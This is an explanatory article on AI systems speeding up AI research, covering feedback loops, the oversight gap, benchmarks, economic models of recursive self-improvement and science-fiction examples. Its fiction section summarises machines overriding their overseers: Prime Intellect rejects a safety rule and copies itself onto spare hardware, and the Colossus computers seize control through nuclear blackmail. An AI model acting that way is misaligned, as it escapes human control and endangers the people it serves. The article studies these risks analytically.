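# AI-accelerated research and the risks of rapid capability gains

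## What it means for AI to speed up research

AI-accelerated research is scientific or technical work in which artificial intelligence systems do tasks that people would otherwise do more slowly. The work may be in chemistry, medicine or mathematics, or it may be the research and engineering that makes AI systems themselves more capable. In AI research, better systems can help developers build the next ones faster, and some researchers expect this feedback loop to compress years of progress into months. Others expect slow experiments, scarce computing power and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas to limit it. The disagreement matters for safety because people do not necessarily test, understand and regulate new systems faster when AI development speeds up.

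### How a learning algorithm takes part in research

Most of the systems that do this work are language models, which are computer programs that contain billions of adjustable numbers. During training, an algorithm shows the model text, compares its guess at the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the numbers slightly to bring the guess closer. After training on enough text, the model can continue a description of an experiment with code that carries it out. Developers then train it further on tasks that a computer can mark, such as maths problems or pieces of software. The model makes many attempts at each task, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to the attempts that passed. Recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on this kind of training, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

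A language model that only produces text can advise a researcher but cannot do the work itself. To let it do the work, engineers connect it to a computer through software that treats part of its output as commands. The computer runs each command and returns the result as text, and the model continues from there, for hundreds of rounds if necessary. Developers call such a system an agent.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides AI research into four activities, and most experimental sciences follow a similar course. First, researchers think of ideas and choose which to pursue. A model can list a hundred ideas in minutes, but ranking them well is more valuable. In one early experiment, AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on standard tests, sometimes more accurately than human experts. Second, researchers design the experiment, which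 in AI research largely means writing and debugging code and preparing data. AI agents have become much better at this. Third, they run the experiment. This may only mean starting a program, but a large training run uses many machines, and engineers watch for signs of failure and intervene when needed. There is little evidence that AI systems help with this work. Finally, researchers analyze the results, and models already help by drawing charts and looking for patterns across many runs.

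Mathematicians establish results by proof rather than experiment, and software can check proofs too. A program called a proof assistant checks each step of a formally written proof against the rules of logic and rejects the proof if a step fails. A model can write the formal proof and try again after each rejection. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the question the mathematician meant to ask.

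### A person, a field and the world outside

Claims about how much AI speeds up research tend to conflate three things. Uplift is how much more work a person or team gets done with AI than without it. Acceleration is an increase in a whole field's rate of progress, such as when it makes two years' worth of progress at the old rate in one year. Change in the outside world is the effect on people outside research, such as when a new medicine reaches a clinic or a job disappears.

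AI can speed up one task far more than it speeds up the whole project. In an invented example, a battery chemist has a 50-week project and spends 10 of those weeks writing simulation code. An AI system lets her write the code five times faster but helps with nothing else, so the project still takes 42 weeks.

| Step | Weeks without AI | Weeks with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and planning | 6 | 6 |
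| Writing code | 10 | 2 |
| Waiting for experiments | 20 | 20 |
| Analysing results | 8 | 8 |
| Writing up and answering reviewers | 6 | 6 |
| Whole project | 50 | 42 |

The fivefold gain in coding speed shortens the project by 16%. Even if the code took no time, the project would still need 40 weeks. The remaining steps are a bottleneck, a part of the work that limits overall speed no matter how fast the other parts become.

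The chemist could rearrange her work. If AI writes her code faster, she might run more simulations and fewer laboratory tests, or start a second project while she waits. Kwa (2026) allows for this in an estimate for the AI company Anthropic, which had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa works at METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helped with nothing else. A standard economic formula then gives an uplift of 8 to the power of 0.5, or about 2.8. The company's overall research also depends on compute, the computing power used to train, run and experiment on AI systems, which faster coding does not multiply. Taking this into account, Kwa estimates that overall research sped up by a factor of roughly 1.8. These figures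 are his own opinion, and some colleagues disagree with them. They also rest on the assumption that a line of code written by AI is as valuable as one written by hand.

That assumption is doubtful, since people use AI to write things they would never have bothered to write themselves. In a survey of AI users, METR (2026) therefore separated uplift in speed (how much less time a task takes) from uplift in value (how much more the person, team or management gets of what they care about). The gap looks larger still in self-reports. Anthropic's staff guessed in October 2026 that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster, while METR put the company's pace at about twice its earlier rate, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

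Even a reliable figure for uplift would not be enough to determine how fast a field is progressing, because extra researchers, human or artificial, may duplicate one another's work, and the easier discoveries tend to come first. One candidate unit for measuring progress in AI is effective compute. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines it by comparing two models, as how many times more compute developers would have needed to match the later model using the earlier model's algorithms. This puts better algorithms and bigger computers on one scale.

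Suppose the chemist's material works and a company then needs four years to plan and build a factory. The eight weeks she saved are about 3% of the time from first idea to first battery. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between narrow capabilities, such as skill at AI research tasks, and broad ones that matter across the economy. Narrow capabilities could rise steeply with little change in the broad ones.

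### When the product is also the tool

A better AI model can start work on its successor within days. This creates a feedback loop, in which what a system produces today becomes an input to the same system tomorrow. A better battery does little to help anyone design the next one, but feedback loops are common in technology. Engineers, for example, have long used better computer chips to run the software with which they design new chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues argue that AI differs in how much of the work it could take over. Each software improvement would then speed up a larger part of the process that made it, and could be used without waiting years for a new chip factory.

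The same paper estimates that if AI systems reached expert level in AI research at running costs like today's, a single leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. If research were fully automated, efficiency improvements at the current pace would expand that workforce a hundredfold within months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. These are estimates about systems that do not yet exist, and several of the paper's authors work for the companies trying to build them. The paper also lists what could slow the loop: diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes such as training runs that take months.

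Three terms used in this subject have different meanings. The feedback loop is the process in which better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems developing more capable successors, but writers disagree about how much of the work people may still do. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reserves the phrase for a system that designs its successor with no human intervention, while Cunningham and colleagues found uses so broad that they would cover almost any technology in history. The phrase is therefore unclear unless a writer says whether people still direct the work. An intelligence explosion is the hypothesis that the loop becomes strong enough to sustain ever faster progress by itself. Economists sometimes use the term more strictly, for capabilities that grow to infinity in finite time,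 and have worked out formal conditions for the milder case of self-sustaining acceleration.

Fast progress does not prove that the feedback loop is driving it, because a company can also move faster by buying more computers. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a model in which the loop can also begin, with each gain amplifying the next, before any acceleration is visible from outside. Acceleration can also begin before research is fully automated, a possibility that METR (2026) found missing from a risk report by Anthropic.

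### Good, Vinge and Bostrom

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician Irving John Good imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, but he wrote that it would be the last invention people need to make only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

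The last step is the weak one, because a machine that can design a better machine may still take longer over each new design than over the one before. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if improvements become harder to find faster than the designer improves, the process fades and no explosion follows. Good also thought that someone would more likely than not build the machine in the twentieth century, which did not happen.

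*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) gave the idea its best-known name and emphasized speed. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer, reasoned that an intelligence greater than ours would drive faster progress, including the creation of still greater intelligences "on a still-shorter time scale". He compared this to the advantage human thought has over natural selection. Natural selection tests solutions on animals in the world, while people can test them in their heads, thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running such tests faster still would leave human affairs as far behind as people have left other animals. Vinge said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He relied mostly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and wrote that if the change never came, hardware would level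 off because engineers could not automate the design work needed to keep improving it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the question of speed into a fraction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In the form given by a summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence 6*, it reads:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

The pace of improvement is optimization power, the effort that goes into improving the system, divided by recalcitrance, how hard the system is to improve. If effort and difficulty both double, the pace stays the same, but if effort doubles while difficulty rises by half, the pace rises by a third. Bostrom was concerned about the point at which the system supplies most of the effort to improve itself, so that each gain increases that effort. He called the transition from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence a slow takeoff if it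 takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so the formula cannot predict which of these will occur, but it does show that the dispute is about whether effort or difficulty grows faster.

### Less time for each step

People worry that AI research will speed up while safety testing and lawmaking do not. Suppose a developer finishes a new model after each advance that used to take a year, and a thorough safety test takes three months. At the old pace, testing takes up a quarter of the time between models. At twice the pace it takes up half, and at four times the pace it takes up all of it. If a law takes two years to draft and pass, the developer finishes two models in that time at the old pace and eight at four times the pace.

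Understanding takes time as well. Chan, Padarath and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight a research process needs and how much people achieve. When agents produce more experiments and code per day, reviewers have more to check. Researchers who no longer do the work by hand may lose the detailed knowledge that helped them spot mistakes. The gap could also shrink, since agents keep fuller records of their work than people do, and AI could take over some of the reviewing. Chan and colleagues wrote their paper largely because there was little data on which effect was stronger.

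Some defences will speed up along with the threats, particularly in computer security, where both sides work in software. Defence is harder in biology. AI could speed up the design of both a virus and a vaccine, but a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each person. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* quotes a more general warning from OpenAI in 2023, that a "concentrated burst of capability gains could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react".

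A developer could respond by slowing down until the tests are done. Whether it does depends on what it would lose by waiting. The most familiar pressure to hurry is commercial rivalry. RAND, an American policy research institute, observed in October 2024 that the companies able to speed up their own research had the best chance of capturing the market for AI, which gives each of them a reason to hand work over to machines before its rivals do. Between states the pressure is military, and a government that expects a rival to turn a modest lead into a decisive one may race or threaten to strike first. Vinge thought such competition ruled out slowing down, because a ban would only ensure that someone else developed the technology first. He mostly asserted this, and he did not consider agreements that each side can check.

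Deadlines add pressure even without a rival. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic was preparing a stock-market listing in November 2026, two months after its chief executive called on the industry to slow down, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Governments also face pressure, and a legislature that has to act quickly may pass rules too broad to be useful or too vague to enforce.

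### Benchmarks, time horizons and capability indices

Knowing how much time is left per step requires measuring how fast capability is rising. Capability here means what an AI system can do when someone asks it to. The basic tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method that developers can use to compare models. Benchmarks for AI research mostly cover software engineering, and few test whether a model can choose a good research question. A model that scores well also may not do as well in an office where the task is vague and the code is old.

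METR's time horizon expresses a model's test results in human working time. METR times skilled people on tasks of varying length, then has the model attempt the same tasks. The horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. A two-hour horizon means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. It does not mean that the model works for two hours, or that anyone could rely on it for a two-hour job. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the test tasks are tidier than real work, which METR acknowledges.

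Individual benchmarks become less useful for comparing models as scores approach full marks. The research institute Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, to compare models from different years on the same scale. Anthropic keeps its own version, called AECI. A point on such an index has no everyday meaning, so the useful comparison is between rates of increase. Thomas gives an example in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* of an index that used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 30, so its pace has doubled. This doubling measures progress in test scores, not the time that any team saved or the date of the next model, and the size of the change depends partly on whether the analyst fits a straight line, a line with a bend in it or a curve.

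## Stories in which a machine invents faster-than-light travel

Writers imagined machines doing research long before anyone could measure how much machines helped, and some wrote stories in which one invents faster-than-light travel. An early example is Isaac Asimov's short story "Escape!", which *Astounding Science Fiction* published as "Paradoxical Escape" in August 1945, twenty years before Good's paper on the intelligence explosion.

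### Two companies and one engine

In the version that Asimov reprinted in *I, Robot* (1950), every large industrial laboratory is trying to develop an interstellar engine. Two robot makers, U.S. Robots and Consolidated Robots, lead the field because each owns a giant thinking machine. Consolidated gives its machine everything known about the problem, and the machine breaks beyond repair. The company then brings the same five tons of figures to U.S. Robots and offers to pay for an explanation of why there is no solution, or twice as much for a solution. The managers of U.S. Robots suspect a trap, since Consolidated needs at least six years to build a new machine and would gain if theirs broke too. They sign anyway because they think they can find the dangerous part of the problem without harming their machine, report that there is no solution, and have the engine to themselves in a year or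 two.

The danger comes from the laws that Asimov's robots obey. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey people unless this conflicts with the First. If the only solution to a problem kills someone, a robot cannot give that solution, and if people also urgently demand an answer, the robot can neither answer nor refuse, a conflict that can burn out its circuits. Consolidated's machine, a pure calculator, failed at once. The Brain, the machine at U.S. Robots, has the personality of a child, and the company's robot psychologist, Susan Calvin, expects it to hesitate over the dangerous page long enough to hand the page back.

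To keep The Brain calm, Calvin tells it beforehand that if a page involves harm, "we don't mind -- not even about death", and that it should just stop and return the page. The Brain reads for hours, returns nothing, and announces that it can build the ship in about two months. The deadly page was there, though, because nobody can stay alive during the jump through the space warp. Calvin works out what happened only once the ship is in flight. She had meant her instruction to make The Brain stop safely, but it let The Brain carry on. Her words had not cancelled the First Law, but they had made death matter slightly less to The Brain, enough for it to look at the equation again and see that the crew would come back to life at the other end. The LitCharts study guide *I, Robot* has Calvin assuring The Brain that the deaths were only temporary, but in Asimov's text she had no idea that they would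 be.

Nobody at the company understands the ship. Robots build it without human direction, and the research director, Alfred Lanning, judges it finished because the robots have stopped moving and no spare pieces are left. Two test pilots go aboard and find no controls or engines, only a dial marked in parsecs (one parsec is about 3.26 light-years). Then the ship leaves with them inside. The company has The Brain's figures for the engine, but its best mathematician doesn't notice what the jump does to living things until after take-off. By then Calvin has questioned The Brain for two months, and she still doesn't dare ask outright whether the men will die, because the question might destroy it.

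The pilots return unharmed. The strain had turned The Brain into a practical joker, which fed them beans and milk but took care to keep them safe. The ending is comic, but the decision to build the ship was reckless, since Calvin had warned before construction began that the machine might only believe it had solved the problem. Lanning chose to let it build the ship and then test it. The Brain found its answer in hours and had a ship in two months, but its owners needed longer than that to understand the answer. They were trying to beat a rival, and researchers have since built formal models of how such competition gives people a motive to cut corners on safety.

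### New physics in under a minute

In *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a novel that the programmer Roger Williams wrote in 1994 and published online in 2002, a chip maker has found a way to send signals faster than light over a few miles. The company calls this the Correlation Effect and uses it to connect the processors of an enormous computer, Prime Intellect. The computer's designer, Lawrence, has given it Asimov's laws. When the company threatens to close the project within two months, Prime Intellect looks for a discovery valuable enough to save it. Prime Intellect has been puzzling over the effect since its first day but lacks the company's secret test data. Lawrence gets the papers and holds them up to its camera. In less than a minute, Prime Intellect works out a new theory of physics in which the effect has unlimited range and can also move matter.

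Prime Intellect is built from the same chips that produce the effect, so it can apply the theory immediately. It makes one small test, adjusts its estimate of a natural constant, and lifts a briefcase. Moments later it moves an angry military adviser into another building. Lawrence tries to add safety rules. The machine accepts bans on altering people or reading their minds without their permission, but it rejects a ban on manipulating their surroundings, because it has found a dying patient in a nearby hospital and the First Law compels it to help her. Treating her takes more computing power than it has, so it copies its own circuits into a stock of spare silicon. About twenty minutes later it has an extension nearly ten times as powerful as the original machine. The First Law, which was meant to protect people, has triggered Good's feedback loop in its fastest form.

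An adviser in the novel remarks that Prime Intellect makes Colossus, the computer in D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), look like a pocket calculator. Jones's book takes the loss of understanding further, though it contains no starship. The American government hands its nuclear weapons to Colossus, which Kirkus Reviews (1967) described as a machine that nobody can touch, let alone turn off. The Soviet Union has a similar machine, Guardian. When the two are connected, they start with mathematics and soon exchange scientific theories beyond human knowledge, too quickly for either side to follow. SF Encyclopedia's *Jones, D F* singles out this scene as impressive. The two governments cut the connection, partly because they fear for their military secrets. Each computer then fires a missile and refuses to stop the other's until the connection is restored. The governments give in, but thousands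 of people die.

According to EBSCO's *The Colossus Trilogy*, the machines end up in charge of world policy because they control the world's nuclear weapons, which people had given them before the machines exchanged any equations. Their new science has little to do with the takeover. The plots differ in what a machine needs to put a discovery to use. The Brain needs a workforce and a building site, Prime Intellect needs nothing it does not already have, and Colossus could have threatened cities without discovering anything. A real system that designs a drug is closer to The Brain, since some experiments cannot be hurried, while one that writes software for the computers it runs on is closer to Prime Intellect.

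### What relativity forbids

All three authors could choose what their machines discovered, but the laws of nature limit what a real researcher, human or artificial, can discover. Faster-than-light travel is a good test case because physicists have strong reasons to think it impossible.

Albert Einstein's special theory of relativity (1905) gives the energy of a moving object as

energy = mc² ÷ √(1 − v²/c²)

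where m is its mass, v its speed and c the speed of light. As v approaches c, the number under the root approaches zero and the energy grows without limit. To reach 90% of the speed of light, a ship needs energy of motion equal to about 1.3 times mc², the energy contained in its own mass. At 99% it needs about 6 times as much as mc², and at 99.99% about 70 times. No finite amount of fuel gets it to 100%. A better engine does not help, because the formula contains nothing about engines.

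Relativity also creates a problem for any other way of travelling faster than light. Observers moving relative to one another can disagree about which of two distant events happened first, but only if light could not have travelled from one event to the other. Causes therefore come before their effects for every observer. If a message travelled faster than light, then for some observers it would arrive before it was sent, and with two such messages the sender could receive a reply before sending the question.

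Einstein's general theory of relativity (1915) leaves a possible way around the energy formula. It treats gravity as the bending of space and time, and it limits how fast things move through the space next to them, while space itself may stretch or shrink at any rate. In *The Warp Drive: Hyper-fast Travel Within General Relativity* (1994), the physicist Miguel Alcubierre described a bubble that uses this freedom. Space contracts in front of the bubble and expands behind it, and a ship inside is carried along without moving through the space around it. He specified the bubble with a metric, a formula for the separation between two nearby events:

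ds² = −c²dt² + (dx − v f dt)² + dy² + dz²

Here dt is the time between the events, dx, dy and dz are the differences in position, and v is the speed of the bubble. Far from the ship, f is 0 and the formula describes ordinary empty space. Inside the bubble, f is 1 and space moves along with the ship at speed v. The formula allows v to exceed c. The crew would feel no acceleration, and their clocks would match clocks far away.

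Alcubierre chose how he wanted space to bend and then calculated what would cause it, the reverse of how physicists usually work. He found that it would take negative energy, meaning regions that contain less energy than empty space. Ordinary matter and light have positive energy. Quantum theory allows small negative amounts, for example between two metal plates placed extremely close together, but it also seems to restrict how much can exist and for how long. Michael Pfenning and Larry Ford applied such a restriction to the warp bubble in 1997 and calculated that one big enough for a ship would take more negative energy than the equivalent of all the mass in the visible universe. In 1999, Chris Van Den Broeck reduced the requirement to a few times the mass of the Sun by changing the bubble's shape, but nobody knows how to produce that much either. The crew also couldn't turn or stop the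 bubble once it moved faster than light, because no signal from the ship could reach the bubble's front wall.

AI could speed up research on faster-than-light travel. Suppose a warp drive is possible and physicists would need 200 years to find a design. AI systems that made their research a hundred times faster would cut the search to two years. If no design exists, the same systems would fail a hundred times sooner, or perhaps prove that the task is impossible. Mathematicians tried for some two thousand years to construct a square equal in area to a given circle using only compass and straightedge, until Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that it is impossible. More mathematicians might have found the proof earlier, but the construction would still have been impossible.

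Current physics may be wrong, as the machine discovers in Prime Intellect, and faster research could expose the error sooner. But a new theory would still have to agree with relativity wherever experiments have confirmed it, and faster research would not change whether nature allows a loophole for faster-than-light travel.

The same argument is little reassurance about AI itself. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level intelligence is clearly possible in a small, low-power physical object. Nobody has a comparable proof for machines far beyond that level, but no known law rules them out in the way relativity rules out a faster-than-light rocket. Doubts about an intelligence explosion therefore have to be about how long the search takes and how much it costs.

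### What a story can and cannot show

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, complained that people who hear about the subject immediately bring up films or Asimov's robots. He argued that an author chooses the events of a story, so they cannot count as observations of anything. Even a careful author has to pick one outcome. A hero cannot enter an alien ship carrying a sword with 30% probability and a crowbar with 20%. Readers then tend to judge other futures by how much they resemble the vivid one in the story, even when they know it is fiction.

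Adding details to a story can make it easier to follow, and so easier to believe, even as it makes the story less likely to come true. The plot of *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* requires that physics permit the Correlation Effect, that the old test data contain enough clues, that the machine's own chips be able to produce the effect, and that nobody cut the power in time. If each of these had an even chance given the ones before, there would be a one in sixteen chance that all four would come true.

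Williams's notes on his novel are the best evidence that the speed of a fictional discovery is not evidence of how fast real research can move. He writes that he had to assume a universe that permits what the machine does. Getting from faster-than-light signals to control over physical reality took a couple of thousand years in his first outline, from 1982, and takes a few years in the finished novel. He had learned nothing in between about how fast physics can advance, and says only that he "compressed things a bit". He also considers the book's account of AI development unrealistic, though the plot needed it. He expected people to discover techniques that work instead of designing a mind line by line, which is closer to how developers train language models today than anything in his chapter on building the computer.

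In *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction*, Walton suspects that fiction may be an especially bad place to think about AI. Walton disputes the usual defence of such stories, which is that they help people prepare by bringing more kinds of people into the debate and by letting readers consider far-fetched fears and dismiss the ones that do not hold up. Most recent stories are still about whether machines can feel or will rebel, and contain little about how machine learning works or about harms unlike a rebellion, such as surveillance or automated decisions that entrench inequality. The essay is mainly about short fiction from roughly the past decade, but the criticism also fits "Escape!". Calvin gets The Brain to talk by humouring it like a sulky child, and an engineer can learn little from that about how to find out why a neural network produced a particular answer.

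The defence does hold for the narrower purpose of finding flaws in a plan. A fire drill can show that an exit is locked whether or not a fire is likely, and a story can be useful in the same way. "Escape!" raises the question of who at a company could have refused the test flight, and *Colossus* raises the question of why anyone would build a weapons system without an off switch. A safety team can ask such questions about a real project without believing the plot. But a drill does not help the owner decide how much to spend on sprinklers, because that depends on how often buildings burn and how fast the fire spreads. It also does not help with dangers that nobody thought to rehearse, which is a good reason to work through several scenarios that contradict one another, including dull ones.

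## Economic models of research that feeds on its own results

Economists have long studied research that builds on its own results, and their models are the main tool for estimating how far AI progress could speed itself up. Many start from a model that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain why technology kept improving at a steady rate although the number of researchers kept rising. With AI systems in place of the researchers, the same model gives a condition under which progress would accelerate by itself. Economists disagree about the numbers that go into this condition and about whether it should also include computing power.

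### Effort against difficulty

Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software. When A doubles, a developer needs half as much compute to train a model of a given ability. Cunningham and colleagues give a sense of the scale: better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of about 700 in seven years. Let S stand for research effort, meaning the number of researchers, human or artificial, adjusted for how much each gets done. Then

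growth rate of A = k × S^λ × A^(−β)

where k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is the return to effort. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. It is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating. With λ = 0.6, doubling the effort speeds up progress by only about half. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.5, each doubling of A slows progress by about 30% unless effort rises to make up for it.

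As long as people do the research, better software does not produce more researchers, so a fixed staff makes slower and slower progress. In other industries, from farming to semiconductors, steady improvement has usually taken ever more research effort.

Now suppose AI does all the research and the company's stock of computers stays the same. Software that is twice as efficient lets the company run twice as many artificial researchers on the same chips, so S grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of S gives

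growth rate of A = k × A^(λ−β)

Economists often compare λ and β using the ratio r = λ/β, which is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each improvement takes less time than the last, so progress speeds up. Progress slows down if r is below 1 and stays exponential if r is exactly 1. Progress can therefore accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, as long as the artificial workforce grows fast enough to compensate.

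In the model, the number of workers grows but their intelligence does not. The philosopher Toby Ord therefore calls the result a labour explosion in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), written for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He treats it as something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

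### Doublings that shorten and doublings that lengthen

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes three months, and β is 0.5. If λ is 0.6, r is 1.2, and each doubling takes 2^(−0.1), or about 0.93, times as long as the one before. The second takes 2.8 months and the third 2.6. The total time is finite, at 3 ÷ (1 − 0.933), or about 45 months, when efficiency becomes infinite in the formula. If λ is 0.4, r is 0.8, and each doubling takes about 1.07 times as long as the one before.

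| Doublings | Efficiency compared with the start | Months if λ = 0.6 | Months if λ = 0.5 | Months if λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 32 times | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| 10 | about a thousand times | 22 | 30 | 42 |
| 20 | about a million times | 34 | 60 | 125 |
| 30 | about a billion times | 39 | 90 | 293 |

The columns look much alike over the first five doublings. An observer a year into the process would struggle to tell which one applied, even though one leads to runaway growth and another to growth that slowly fades.

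In the λ = 0.4 column, progress stays faster than today's for several years before it fades. If algorithms now improve threefold a year, a common estimate, a doubling takes about seven and a half months. Each of the first fourteen doublings in the column takes less time than this. Together they take under six years and make the software about 16,000 times as efficient, while today's pace would make it about 500 times as efficient in the same time. This result assumes that automation immediately cuts the doubling time to three months. Still, even with r below 1, governments and safety teams could face several years of very fast progress before the loop slowed down.

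No real process would follow the λ = 0.6 column to its end. By month 44, the formula gives a doubling time of less than two days, and software is already about 300 quadrillion times as efficient as at the start. Any computation needs a minimum amount of work, so efficiency must have a ceiling. The exponents would probably change long before efficiency reached it, and nobody has measured them anywhere near such levels. Forethought's essay says that probably no one in the field expects the infinity to happen. Researchers use the curve because it may fit well for a while, as an exponential curve fits the early spread of an epidemic.

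### The time it takes to go around the loop

The equation also treats progress as continuous, as if every tiny gain in efficiency immediately helped researchers find the next one. In practice, someone has to find an improvement, test it, train a new model with it and put that model to work. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, even a few days, only a finite number of cycles fit into 45 months. Each cycle adds a finite amount, so efficiency stays finite however large the gains are.

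The curve reaches infinity only if the generation times shrink towards zero fast enough to have a finite sum. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If artificial researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, they then run twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chip factories are not built that quickly, and Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times of any kind could come arbitrarily close to zero. Growth could still be alarming, because in Ord's analysis a strong loop with a fixed generation time typically gives progress that is faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite.

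The delay matters well before any such extreme. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* presents a physicist-style model that Mikhail Burtsev built at the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences. Its central quantity is a reproduction number like the one for an infectious disease. It compares how much a small gain in AI's research ability adds to later research with how much harder the next gain has become. It counts only the part of AI's contribution that survives review, testing and training. If the number is above 1, a small gain grows from one development cycle to the next.

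Suppose the reproduction number is 1.5 and a development cycle takes six months. An extra gain can then multiply by a factor of at most 1.5 per cycle, or 2.25 per year, no matter how many chips and researchers the company adds. If the company cut the cycle to three months, the limit would rise to about 5 per year. A compulsory three-month safety test at the end of each shorter cycle would bring it back to 2.25. This would be true even if the test made the research no less productive, provided that the company waited for the result before using the new model to develop the next one.

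Burtsev's model also covers companies that learn from one another. In an invented example, each of two developers has a reproduction number of 0.7 for its own work, so each loop would fade in isolation. Each also gains 0.4 from the other's improvements, through published papers, staff who change jobs, or shared tools. The reproduction number for the pair is then 1.1, so gains grow as they pass back and forth. Someone who measured only the loop inside a single company could miss this growth.

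Amplification can also end on its own. As a research approach nears its limits, further gains get harder to find, and the reproduction number falls back below 1. A new approach would raise those limits.

### Experiments need computers too

So far in this section, research effort has meant only labour, but AI researchers also need a great deal of compute to run experiments. Josh You, of Epoch AI, estimated that about 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs of its products. If AI systems multiplied the labour a hundredfold while the number of chips stayed fixed, most of the new researchers might have to wait for compute to run their experiments.

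How serious this is depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. An elasticity of 0.5 means that when compute becomes 1% dearer relative to labour, a company that minimizes its costs shifts its mix of labour to compute by only 0.5%. The lower the elasticity, the more the company needs both. If labour (L) and experimental compute (E) have equal weight and the elasticity is 0.5, the standard formula becomes

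research output = 2 ÷ (1/L + 1/E)

with both inputs set to 1 at the start. When L becomes enormous, 1/L disappears and output approaches 2. Unlimited AI labour only doubles research output. But the result is very sensitive to the elasticity:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
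| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

Adding this bottleneck can turn the runaway case into a slowdown. At the start, when the two inputs are balanced, a 1% increase in labour raises output by only 0.5%. This cuts the effective return to AI labour from 0.6 to 0.3, which is below β, so progress slows from the first doubling. With an elasticity below 1, extra labour also helps less and less as labour becomes abundant.

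A good reply to this is that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. If doubling software efficiency doubles the number of useful experiments, both inputs double, output doubles and the bottleneck disappears. The reply fails if useful experiments have to grow along with the newest models. A technique that works on a small model may not work on a large one, in which case researchers have to test it on increasingly large models.

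Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu ran into this problem in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), when they estimated the elasticity from data on leading AI companies. Labour and compute looked like easy substitutes when they counted compute in the ordinary way, but like complements, needed in roughly fixed proportions, when they counted how many experiments at the scale of the newest models the compute could support. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. The data come from a small number of companies, and nobody can tell from them which way of counting is right.

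A better answer would require experiments at the companies themselves. A developer could randomly give some teams more researchers and others more compute, though this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper substitute: asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, and twice both. If doubling the staff alone helped nearly as much as doubling both, compute would not be much of a bottleneck yet.

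### Why estimates of r disagree

Nobody can observe λ and β directly, but their ratio follows from two growth rates. Suppose A has been growing at a constant rate. Then the push from rising effort must exactly offset the drag from harder ideas, so λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of A. Rearranged,

r = λ/β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of effort

Cunningham and colleagues use this shortcut. They assume that efficiency and effort have both tripled each year, which gives r = 1, exactly on the line between speeding up and slowing down. The estimates they collected for the growth of efficiency vary a good deal, though. If effort triples each year, those estimates imply the following values of r:

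| Estimate of yearly gains in efficiency | What it covers | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | First stage of training, small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | First stage of training, largest models | 0.8 |
| 3 times | First stage of training | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | All stages of development | 1.1 |
| 10 times | All stages of development | 2.1 |

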